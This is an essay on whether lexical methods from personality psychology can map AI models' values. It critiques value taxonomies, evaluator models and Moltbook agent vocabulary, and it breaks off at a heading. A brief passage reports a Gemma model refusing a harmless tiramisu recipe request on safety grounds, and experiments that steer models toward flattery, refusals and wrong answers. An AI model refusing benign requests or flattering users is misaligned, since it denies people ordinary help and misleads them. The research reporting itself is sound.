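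1. Words for personality describe what others can observe, and leave open what causes it.
2. Attributes that people find worth noticing get words, and frequent use keeps those words alive.
3. The more important an attribute is, the more fully language represents it, whether through many near-synonyms in one language or through a word in nearly every language.
4. Because a language has a limited number of single words for personality, they make a defensible sample of attributes.
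5. Describing people is mainly the work of adjectives, which distinguish members of the same species.
6. Descriptions in phrases and sentences have much the same structure as descriptions in single words.
7. The method suits the study of beings that communicate in language, and would not suit physics or chemistry.
8. The most important dimensions are the ones that recur across samples, methods and languages.

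The premise about phrases and sentences applies to models fairly well. Saucier and Goldberg observe that "courageous" on a questionnaire implies the sentence "I am typically courageous", and a model's "accuracy" can stand for a sentence in the same way. But the premise about near-synonyms applies poorly, because a large cluster in a model's lexicon may only reflect what mattered to the people who wrote the training text. English has many words for warmth and hostility because people have long had to deal with warm and hostile people, and a model trained on English inherits these clusters.

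Saucier and Goldberg compare trait words to everyday notions such as height and weight, which a science of physical differences needs but can't stop at. Keeping to the surface in this way makes the hypothesis easier to apply to machines, because anyone can see that one chatbot is terser than another without knowing why. But Biedma and colleagues word their assumption as one about a model's parameters. Lexical studies of people never made a claim of this kind, and the two hypotheses have little in common:

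- **About a community:** if a difference among its members matters to them, their language comes to have a word for it.
- **About a model:** if a value matters to how the model behaves, its parameters represent that value in a form that corresponds to a single word.

Dictionaries and counts of the adjectives people use for their acquaintances can support the claim about communities, but they have no bearing on the claim about models. The fact that English has the word "brave" doesn't show that a brave person's brain stores courage as a word.

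Ye and colleagues don't make the claim about parameters, but they also change the premise. They say the human studies rest on the principle that language evolves to capture "salient and socially relevant individual differences". Their own version, that language captures all salient values, doesn't mention differences or anyone to whom they are relevant.

A claim about a model's parameters needs evidence from inside models, and researchers have begun to collect some. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, gave several open models a set of 26,334 real user queries and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers by whether they expressed a given one of Schwartz's ten values. While a model writes, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers averaged these activations over the answers in each group and subtracted:

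value vector = (average when the answer expresses the value) − (average when it doesn't)

Adding this vector to the activations made the models express the value more strongly, so it does more than correlate with the behaviour. Vectors extracted from English text also worked in other languages, including on Chinese and Korean versions of a values questionnaire. The researchers traced each vector to many separate neurons. A value inside a model therefore looks like a direction spread over much of the network, which is hard to describe as a word in any particular language.

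Han and colleagues' results give some support for using human categories, because the relations among their ten vectors resembled the ones in Schwartz's theory. But they took the ten values as given. To find support for Biedma and colleagues' assumption, someone would have to search a model's internals without a preset list of values and then check whether the values they found had one-word names.

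Calling a person warm is useful because other people are cold. "Accurate" may distinguish one chatbot from another, but it may only distinguish chatbots from people, just as "furry" distinguishes cats from fish but rarely one cat from another. Many of ValueLex's questions address the model as a language model, which invites words that distinguish chatbots from people. Factor analysis drops a word on which all models score the same, but it can't add a missing word for a difference among models.

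Saucier and Goldberg say chemistry has no lexical method because atoms, like stars and bodily organs, don't communicate with each other in language. If they did, scientists would certainly want to study the concepts in their language. Models do communicate in language, so this explanation doesn't rule out a lexical method for them. But Saucier and Goldberg study people's language because people are a social species whose dealings with one another shape their words. Models use words that people shaped, so studying those words would teach us about the language rather than about the models.

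Some clusters of words also recur across languages. The Big Five do not appear in every language, but Saucier and Goldberg found four clusters that stay separate in almost all of them when researchers keep enough factors: sociability, warmth and generosity, orderliness and industriousness, and anxiety. This is impressive because speakers of German, Korean and Hungarian built much of their vocabulary separately. When Turkish ratings reproduced the Big Five, however, Saucier and Goldberg cautioned that the raters were university students in a partly Westernised society.

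Nothing comparable is available for models. Asking one model the same questions in German and in Korean doesn't help, because a single network learned both languages. Comparing models from different companies is somewhat better, but their training text overlaps, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between Korean and German speakers.

### Whether models are building a vocabulary of their own

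Many models now exchange text with one another as well as with people. If groups of them came to share terms for differences that matter when they interact, the original hypothesis might apply to them directly, and their vocabulary would be worth studying for the reasons Saucier and Goldberg give.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that models can settle on shared terms. In its naming game, 24 copies of a model played in random pairs. Each copy picked a name from a list of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. Each copy's prompt included a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a group.

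With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, a version of Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. In one set of trials with two letters, a copy that had matched its partner in the first round kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. So a letter that got slightly ahead tended to spread. The groups also favoured particular letters when single copies had shown no preference at the start.

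This shows that a convention can arise among models without anyone imposing it. But the game leaves out most of what matters to the lexical hypothesis. The researchers supplied the names and the reward for matching. The names were letters that didn't describe anything, so the models had no difference to notice, whereas speakers have to notice a difference between people before they need a word like "stingy".

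A less controlled case is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and found that 9.4 per cent of messages contained distinctive phrases such as "my human". That phrase seems to name something that matters to agents, but it describes a relationship with a user rather than a way in which agents differ. Holtz finds no parallel for such phrases in human social media, but people who post in the voice of their cat do write "my human", so the agents may have inherited this phrase too. New words also had little chance to catch on, because about 93 per cent of comments got no reply and a third of all messages were exact copies of popular templates.

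Later studies disagree about whether Moltbook's vocabulary is settling. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tracked every word and every sequence of up to five words. For each day, they measured what share of those in use was new and what share had just appeared for the last time. Both rates levelled off well above zero. They also found that agents hardly adapted to their partners, and that the site had no shared memory of its influential members. The turnover is weak evidence on its own, since any busy human forum also keeps producing new five-word sequences. The lack of adaptation is more of a problem, because useful words stay in use when people pick them up from one another.

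Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, had 100 days of data, with 3.1 million posts from about 179,000 agents. They compared 42 of the site's topical forums by how often each used the 10,000 commonest words, with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*) ÷ 2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)) ÷ 2

*P* and *Q* are the word frequencies in two forums, and *H* is entropy, which is high when a forum spreads its usage over many words. The divergence is zero if the two forums have the same word frequencies, and it grows as those frequencies differ more. The average divergence over all pairs of forums rose from 0.39 in week 5 to 0.52 in week 22.

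The forums developed distinct vocabularies, but the agents did not learn them. Agents that stayed a long time showed no significant drift towards their forum's way of writing. New agents tended to arrive with a style that already fitted, and those whose posts fitted stayed active longer. Posts close to a forum's average content also tended to get more votes. Votes could in principle partly serve the same function as repeated use among people, by keeping a term in view even if no agent ever changed its habits. But much of the divergence could reflect subject matter. The forum whose posts grew alike fastest was named after USDC, a digital currency, and discussing a currency requires specific vocabulary whatever the forum's members are like.

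None of these studies looked for words that agents use to describe one another, the kind of words the lexical hypothesis is about. Such words may exist, and somebody could search the Moltbook archive for them. But finding them would not support the existing value taxonomies, because their lexicons come from models' answers to prompts, not from what models wrote to one another.

### Starting from what people call machines

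People now talk constantly about how models differ, and they have adapted words to do so, such as "hallucinate" for stating invented facts. This suggests a more faithful way to apply the hypothesis to machines, which is to treat users as the community. Users observe machines, are affected by the differences between them, and tell other users. All the conditions that make the hypothesis plausible for people then hold again, except that the words have had only a few years to settle. But a researcher who accepts this argument should collect words from users, not from models.

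Two groups did so before the current kind of chatbot existed. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, looked for adjectives that describe voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They asked 135 people for five adjectives each, which gave 228 different ones. They had 30 people carry out tasks with three assistants and then describe them, which gave 176. From 30,000 online reviews they extracted 383, of which 288 had not come up in the survey or the laboratory. After adding Goldberg's list of 339 adjectives for people and pruning the whole collection, they had 349, and 744 people rated an assistant on all of them. Factor analysis gave ten dimensions:

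| Dimension | Typical adjectives |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, negligent, deceitful |
| Dysfunctional | reckless, lazy, inoperable |
| Serviceable | informative, functional, accurate |
| Unstable | nervous, depressive, grumpy |
| Approachable | peaceful, easy-going, gentle |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, funny, playful |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, willing, likeable |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, scrupulous, diplomatic |
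| Self-Conscious | independent, assertive, creative |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, fake |

These dimensions differ from the Big Five. Agreeableness is spread over several of them, and the last one would not have come from a list of words made to describe people. The result supports the suspicion that such a vocabulary leaves out some of what people notice about machines.

The study is a weaker guide to how machines differ. Each participant rated only one of three assistants, so most of the variation in the ratings must come from differences among the 744 raters. In the human studies, the raters mostly described themselves or different acquaintances, so the people they described varied too. The dimensions are also strongly evaluative. For example, Confrontational and Unstable, both unfavourable, correlate at 0.64.

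Völkel and colleagues call their model an initial step, and some of their results support that description. The ten dimensions account for 49 per cent of the variation, and 86 of the 349 adjectives didn't clearly belong to any of them. Only 18 adjectives in the final list had turned up in all three searches. With so little overlap, a fourth search would probably have found many more, so we can't assume the list has the completeness that makes a dictionary attractive.

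Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, studied what they call partner models, meaning people's beliefs about how well a conversation partner can communicate. Their 21 participants talked to a researcher, to Siri and to Alexa, and then wrote down pairs of opposites that captured how the three compared. Doyle and colleagues added pairs from existing questionnaires, and two experts helped to cut the total from 401 to 51. Then 356 users rated the assistant they used most. A principal component analysis, for which the researchers kept 23 of the pairs, gave three dimensions:

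- competence and dependability (capable or incapable, reliable or uncertain), with 24 per cent of the variation
- human-likeness (warm or cold, life-like or tool-like), with 16 per cent
- cognitive flexibility (flexible or inflexible, spontaneous or predetermined), with 9 per cent

The second of these is partly due to the design. If people compare two machines with a human, many of their words will distinguish machines from humans, whether or not those words help much in distinguishing Siri from Alexa. The premise about members of one species is therefore a problem for user-based lexicons as well.

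One study found ten dimensions and the other found three, but they started with different words, pruned them differently and used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep, so the disagreement is less worrying than it looks. Both include competence, as ValueLex does. Users most need to know how competent an assistant is, so it is not surprising that people use many words for competence when they describe assistants, or that assistants learn to use many when they describe themselves.

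Both studies, however, describe the character that users perceive, not the assistant's values. A user can tell that an assistant is cheerful without learning which value it would put first when two conflict. For a taxonomy of values, researchers would need the words people use to describe what a model seems to care about, and ratings of many models by people who know more than one. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

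### New words for machine concepts

If the inherited vocabulary doesn't fit, another option is to add to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines categorize the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, who still have no name for whatever pattern lay behind it. In chess, researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn at least some machine concepts that are new to them.

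They also worry that familiar labels can make researchers forget that a machine's version of a concept probably differs from ours. For example, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people of the difference. The same worry applies to a factor named "Integrity".

One objection is that ordinary language can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this but reply that long descriptions are clumsy, as it would be to explain what a house is every time we mentioned one. If some of a machine's values take a paragraph to describe, a value taxonomy built by searching for single words will miss them. Ye and colleagues also allow short phrases, but this only partly solves the problem.

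They add one entry to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. They put the new word into prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjust the numbers until the word makes the preferred answer more likely. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

One of their experiments is close to the subject of values. They had Gemma, an open model from Google, write several answers to each of many requests and score them itself. They then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, so that it meant "good" by Gemma's own scoring. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model produced an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely "not" good, it refused, citing safety. Refusals had often been its lowest-scoring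 answers. The average scores were 3.8 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good", apparently out of 5, a modest difference in the intended direction.

A follow-up gives the best available evidence on whether single words are enough. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple features of answers. They then asked the model, a small version of Gemma, to explain each new word, either in a description or with one-word synonyms, and tested the explanations by putting them into prompts in place of the new word. The figures show how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each version closed, so a figure above 100 per cent means that it overshot:

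| Feature | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, while the best existing single word did less than half as well on average. These are features of style and behaviour in one small model, and people already have a name for flattery, so the result provides little evidence about values people have never named. But it is evidence against the assumption that whatever matters in a model will have a one-word label the model can supply.

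In an informal first experiment, the researchers trained a word for single-sentence answers, and Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to mean "brief". An ordinary English word can therefore work differently in a model from how it works among people, so anyone who takes a list of a model's value words at face value may misunderstand them.

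Models can also invent words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, report that a model occasionally answered with new words when they asked it about a trained word. These words would become part of a vocabulary only if other speakers adopted them.

So far, developers have treated such words mainly as tools. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes how they create a new word from a copy of the entry for "thing" and train it to stand for a trait that worries them. They then use that word as the model's only standing instructions during further training, and delete it before release.

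In all of these experiments, a researcher first picks a contrast, such as flattering versus plain answers, and then trains a word for it. New words can fill a gap that somebody has already noticed, but we have no more reason to think a list of them is complete than we do for a list of questionnaire items.

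## The charge of circularity and the replies

Researchers who describe models using existing human words for values may also be accused of finding in models only what people put there. A critic who calls this work circular could mean any of three things. First, models learned from human writing about fairness and prudence, and researchers now report fairness and prudence as discoveries. Second, the software that names and scores values also learned from people what a value is. Third, researchers judge taxonomies for models partly by how closely they match the one Schwartz made for humans. These charges need separate answers, because a study could avoid any one of them and still be open to the other two.

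### Human words in the training text

Finding "fairness" or "stingy" in a model's lexicon is weak evidence about the model, because it could have picked up either word from its training text. But the main result of a psycholexical study is which words go together, so the charge about training text is serious only if the text also determines those groupings.

Some evidence suggests that the lexical hypothesis might justify value taxonomies for machines. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used data from a website where 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". They calculated how strongly each pair of 385 scales correlated across 2,000 characters. Then they had a small open model from the Qwen family act out both ends of every scale in invented situations, and subtracted its average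 activations at one end from those at the other to get a direction for each scale. The similarities between these directions correlated at 0.77 with the correlations from the human ratings.

Near-synonyms alone could produce such agreement, so Geng and colleagues grouped the scales that people treat as almost interchangeable and dropped every pair within a group. About 79 per cent of the pairs remained, and the correlation fell only to 0.71. The model's activations evidently reflect which traits tend to occur in the same character, as well as which words have similar meanings.

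The same model acted out both ends of every scale, so the table can't describe the model's own character. A model with any dispositions, or none, could have this structure. Geng and colleagues think the structure is latent in language, but they did not test whether the model uses it.

This gives the charge some force. In one of their prompts based on Schwartz's values, Ye and colleagues told a model to answer as an assistant that desires an exciting life. A model given this prompt may reproduce what writers generally say about thrill-seekers, including that they care little for safety. The negative correlation between adventure and safety would then come from the training text.

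### What the scoring tools learned

The charge about tools is more specific, and we can check it by tracing what each tool learned from. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Kaleido, the model that named the values in Ye and colleagues' study. The researchers started with 1.3 million short descriptions of situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, that people had typed into an online demonstration called Delphi. They filtered these down to 31,000. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and marked whether each one supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. Kaleido learned from the resulting 218,000 entries, which include about 4,200 distinct values.

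Sorensen and colleagues wanted to model human values, and they define values as goods or ideals that people pursue. Their quality checks suit that purpose. They asked crowdworkers to add any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed, and got suggestions only 0.35 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that Kaleido's values are comprehensive. But people who look over a list of considerations about white lies are unlikely to notice that it lacks a value only a machine would have.

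Some of the wording in the final taxonomy can be traced to this source. Kaleido's sample outputs for the situation of driving at the maximum speed of the road include "rule-following" and "law-abiding behavior", and both phrases reappear in Ye and colleagues' factor Rule-Following. They probably reflect Kaleido's labeling more than the way the 33 models express themselves. GPT-4, the source of Kaleido's training labels, was also one of those 33 models, along with three other members of the GPT-4 family.

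ValueLlama, the evaluator model, was trained on the same GPT-4 collection and on ValueBench, which contains 453 values and about 2,000 items from 44 questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. The 50 values that ValueLlama's developers held out for testing also came from human questionnaires.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* suggests that ValueLlama learned the correlations between values during training, and that this makes its measurements more coherent. This is an advantage when measuring someone on values we already understand. But a psycholexical study is supposed to discover which values go together, and an evaluator that has already learned correlations between values can reproduce them in the results.

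Ye and colleagues scored each value on all of a respondent's answers. ValueLlama may classify a single statement about giving a sister a say in a decision as relevant to equity, equality, empathy, respect and justice, so that all five scores rise together. This must happen often, since the average conversation in their coverage check matched dozens of the 123 values.

The prompts support the same conclusion. The one that generated the questions begins "You are an expert in human values" and has the model pose as a user seeking advice, for instance on whether to choose a career they love or one that pays well. It also includes a warning against questions that would make a model reply that it is only an AI. The warning is sensible for getting usable answers, but it excludes situations that only a machine would face. The prompt for extracting statements, which Ye and colleagues took from their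 earlier work, gives Schwartz's values of universalism and tradition as examples. Its worked example is a blog post by someone preparing to take religious vows.

ValueLex avoids this problem because it uses neither Kaleido nor ValueLlama. But Biedma and colleagues refined their word groups with embeddings, so word meaning entered their taxonomy by design.

### Schwartz's values as the standard of success

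Ye and colleagues criticised ValueLex because its lexicon lacked three of Schwartz's values and because its words occurred together in ways that contradicted his circle. Their earlier paper similarly uses the circle as the main test of whether a measure works. Questionnaires and ValueBench failed that test because nearly all their correlations were positive. Even after the researchers centred the scores to correct for models that agree more than others, the results didn't fit the circle. Only ValueLlama's scores did reasonably well.

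Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they filter out methods that don't reproduce the human structure, because a method that found a different structure would have looked broken. The researchers trust a method that reproduces the human structure, then use it to find the structure of models' values. It is therefore not very informative that this method finds compatible and opposing values arranged around a circle.

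There is also no clear rule for what would count as failure. Ye and colleagues take agreement with Schwartz as a sign of validity, but when Rationality doesn't correlate strongly with any of his values, they take this as a real difference between models and people. Either reading may be correct, but we need an independent reason to treat one departure from Schwartz's circle as a fault and another as a discovery.

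The natural defence is that any instrument should first be tested where we know the answer. The developers tested theirs on 791 blogs written by people, and most of Schwartz's values came out roughly where his theory puts them. Their evidence about individual bloggers is much weaker. When they compared their scores with those from an established dictionary of value words, the matching scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09.

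The dictionary is itself a poor standard. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) used it to score stories by 408 people in three studies. The average correlations with the writers' own value ratings were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.01. So low agreement with the dictionary doesn't prove that ValueLlama is wrong about the bloggers. But we would also expect a plausible map of values and little evidence about individuals if the map came mostly from the evaluator's knowledge of words.

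### Factors without any values

We can show that this is possible in principle with an illustration, in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose that software represents each text as a list of numbers, **t**, and each value word *i* as another list, **w**ᵢ, scaled to length 1. A text's score on a word is its projection on that word's vector:

score on word *i* = **t** · **w**ᵢ

The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Now let the texts be pure noise, so that every entry of **t** is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score then also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the scores on two words is the average of their product over all texts:

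*r*(*i*, *j*) = average of (**t** · **w**ᵢ)(**t** · **w**ⱼ) = **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ

The second step works because products of two different entries of **t** average to zero, while the square of each entry averages to 1. For vectors of length 1, **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, the usual measure of similarity between embeddings. So the correlation between two "values" equals the similarity of the two words.

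Take four words in two pairs, equity with equality and adventure with boldness. Let the cosine be 0.8 within a pair and 0.1 between words from different pairs. A principal component analysis of these correlations gives:

| What the component contrasts | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all four words count equally) | 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0 | 50% |
| Equity and equality against adventure and boldness | 1 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6 | 40% |
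| Equity against equality | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 5% |
| Adventure against boldness | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 5% |

Any researcher would keep two components, which together explain 90 per cent of the variance. After rotation, each word loads 0.95 on the factor for its own pair and 0.05 on the other. The factors are very clean, and a researcher could name them "fairness" and "daring", but the texts were random numbers, so the factors do not reflect anyone's values.

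Real dispositions would appear as departures from the cosines. Suppose the respondents also differ in one tendency that is independent of the noise. Each standard deviation of this tendency raises the scores on equity and equality by 0.5 and lowers the scores on adventure and boldness by 0.5. Each score now has variance 1 + 0.25. The correlation within a pair becomes (0.8 + 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = 0.84, and the correlation between pairs becomes (0.1 − 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = −0.12. The within-pair correlation has barely changed, and most of it still comes from the words. The evidence about the respondents is in the fall of the between-pair correlation from 0.10 to −0.12.

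The illustration shows that clean factors don't by themselves establish that anybody has the values they name. It doesn't show that Ye and colleagues' factors arose in the same way, because ValueLlama doesn't compute projections and models' answers aren't noise.

### An older dispute about ratings of people

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis, that people who rate others from memory fill the gaps with traits that seem to belong together. For example, a rater who remembers a former colleague as friendly but can't recall whether she was helpful might rate her high on both. If enough raters do this, friendliness and helpfulness will correlate in the ratings even if friendly colleagues are no more helpful than others.

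Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe Shweder and D'Andrade's hypothesis as the claim that correlations in ratings from memory depend more on relations of meaning than on how often behaviours actually occur together. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that personality traits are largely a fiction that our concepts sustain.

Romer and Revelle reply that meaning plays a part in observing behaviour as well as in remembering it. An observer who notes that somebody "criticised" a colleague has already applied a concept, so we can't compare the ratings with a concept-free record of behaviour. A match between ratings and word meanings therefore doesn't prove that the ratings are distorted. The word meanings could also reflect real patterns in behaviour, if people came to see friendliness and helpfulness as similar because they often met both in the same person.

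Another reply limits the hypothesis to certain words. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade distinguish terms for behaviour, such as verbs, from trait adjectives, and argue that similarity of meaning affects only the adjectives. This counts against value lexicons, because words such as "equity" and "prudence" are at least as abstract as trait adjectives.

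An evaluator model has one advantage over Shweder and D'Andrade's raters, since it works from the text rather than from memory. But it still has to judge which concepts apply to a statement, and it will tend to apply related concepts together.

### How much structure comes from meaning alone

Judgements of meaning can reproduce Schwartz's circle fairly well. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) ran seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil. They asked participants how similar the values are, not how important they find them. In the last study, 152 people arranged 57 value words on a screen, placing similar ones close together. The average map matched Schwartz's model at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect fit. The same people also rated how important each value was to them, and a map based on those ratings matched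 the map of meanings at 0.74.

The maps are not identical, and these figures somewhat overstate their agreement, because the method rotates one map to fit the other as closely as possible. Coelho and colleagues also cite an earlier study that compared pairs of values directly and found a correlation of only −0.26 between two values' similarity in meaning and the difference in importance that people gave them. They conclude that meaning and motivation are distinct but convergent. If so, we would expect either one to produce a circle in the data, so we can't tell from the circle which of them did.

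Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, needed no respondents. They computed embeddings for the 57 items of a revised Schwartz questionnaire and treated each number in an embedding as one person's rating, much as in the illustration above. The similarities between the resulting value dimensions explained 55 per cent of the variance in the similarities found in human data. Embedding all the items took less than 20 minutes on a laptop.

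The initial results showed no negative correlations because all the items share general features of language that make them look alike. After correction for those features, the oppositions in Schwartz's circle appeared. Negative correlations between opposing values were one of the main signs that ValueLlama's scores were valid, so it matters that a method with no respondents can produce them too.

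Grouping trait words by meaning doesn't always produce the expected structure. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, clustered the embeddings of 2,818 trait adjectives and didn't get the Big Five. Their tightest cluster contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which all have a negative prefix as well as a negative tone. When they clustered 300 questionnaire items instead, four of the Big Five appeared but extraversion did not.

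Some of this failure may be due to the method. The k-means algorithm puts each word in exactly one cluster and has no negative loadings, so it can't represent "kind" and "cruel" as opposite ends of one dimension. Pellert and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Cutler and Condon used principal components on embeddings of trait words and adequately recovered three of the five factors, which suggests that the amount of structure researchers find in word meaning depends on their method.

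In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate respondents. It wrote 310 biographies and then rated itself, as each character, on 1,710 adjectives. This repeated a human study behind HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to something like the Big Five. In the six-factor solution, three factors were highly reliable and resembled their human counterparts. The other three had negative values of Cronbach's alpha, so their words didn't form a coherent scale. The highest loading was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study.

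We would expect such high loadings if one system applied the same understanding of the words to all 310 characters, whereas human raters differ in how they use them. In the seven-factor solution, one factor ran from bold and adventurous to soft-spoken and leisurely. Mercer and colleagues suggest that such factors may reflect associations between words in the model. This factor clearly resembles Risk-Taking, though that could be a coincidence.

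When Fischer and colleagues scored stories their participants wrote, the structure of values also differed from Schwartz's circle, although they could still make out a broad contrast between personal and social values. So scoring text for values doesn't automatically produce the circle. However, their dictionary method only counts words and contains no information about which values belong together, so the result fits the suspicion that an evaluator such as ValueLlama supplies part of the structure.

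### How well the replies hold up

Defenders can point out that a shared vocabulary doesn't determine which values vary together. Coelho and colleagues give the example of family doctors, who presumably need both achievement and benevolence to succeed. These values lie opposite each other on Schwartz's circle, but they could lie side by side in a sample of doctors, even though doctors understand the words as everyone else does. Similarly, models could use our words and still combine the values differently.

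Whether they do is a question for the data. Ye and colleagues correlated their five factors with Schwartz's ten values across their respondents:

| | Social Responsibility | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
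| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | 0.32 | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Risk-Taking correlates positively with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and negatively with security, conformity and tradition. This pattern very nearly matches Schwartz's contrast between openness to change and conservation. Ye and colleagues see such correlations as a partial similarity between models and people.

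But the correlations are hard to interpret, because the two sets of scores overlap. The 24 values that make up Risk-Taking include stimulation, conformity and tradition by name, along with safety and stability, which are close to security in meaning. Self-Competence has six values, and one of them is achievement. With an alpha of 0.761, the average correlation among those six is about 0.35, so each of them should correlate with the whole scale at about

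√((1 + 5 × 0.35) ÷ 6) = 0.68

The reported correlation between Self-Competence and achievement is 0.66. This is no higher than we would expect for any value on the scale, so it adds nothing to the fact that achievement is on the list.

Rationality is a better case for the defenders. None of its correlations with Schwartz's ten values reaches 0.5, so tools made from human value concepts did not force everything into his categories, which counts against the strongest version of the charge about tools. But the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary. Rationality is a short scale with an alpha of 0.722, and the standard correction for measurement error would raise its correlation with universalism from 0.47 to about 0.55. Ye and colleagues also didn't test how well the ten values jointly predict it.

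Word meaning would also predict this result. Objectivity, logic, neutrality and "evidence-based" are close to one another in meaning, and none of them is close to any of Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues say the divergence is consistent with models being more rational than people in many situations, but the correlations can't show this because they reflect differences among models, not how high models score. People scored in the same way might also have a separate Rationality factor, but nobody seems to have checked.

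The best sign that the factors contain more than word meaning is that some words load on unexpected factors. Accuracy and knowledge load on Social Responsibility, together with empathy and teamwork, although by meaning we would group them with objectivity and logic. Something about the answers must explain this, though it may only be the general quality of the advice.

Questionnaires show a similar mixture. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed answers from 50 models to 45 questionnaires and found one dominant dimension on which the models differ. To interpret it, the researchers had people rate 300 of the items for several aspects of meaning. The dimension was associated with whether an item implies an inner life, and also substantially with how socially desirable the item is. So the models differ systematically, but a researcher who relied only on the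 questionnaires' names could easily have misidentified the difference.

Another reply is that participants in human lexical studies also inherited their words, and this doesn't make the Big Five circular. This is a good answer to the charge about training text, since that charge would also rule out every study of people. But it doesn't answer the charge about tools. A person who rates a friend has usually seen how the friend behaves, and can rate them as generous but disorganised even if most generous people they know are tidy. Human studies also came under suspicion, as the dispute over systematic distortion shows. Psychologists needed evidence about what people do to settle that dispute, and researchers who study models need the same kind of evidence about what models do.

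The most ambitious reply is that measurement has to begin with rough concepts, which it can then correct. People could feel heat and cold long before they had thermometers, and they first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Later they used thermometers to correct those feelings. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Researchers could likewise start with human value concepts and end up with better ones.

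This is correct but incomplete. It shows that starting from Schwartz isn't a mistake in itself. But people could use the thermometer to correct their feelings of heat only because they were willing to trust it when the two differed. Researchers studying models' values have kept the same evaluator whatever the results. The clearest mismatch with Schwartz's circle was in the ValueLex data, and it led Ye and colleagues to reject the measure. Adding Rationality is the only step towards correction so far.

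### Controls that would separate words from dispositions
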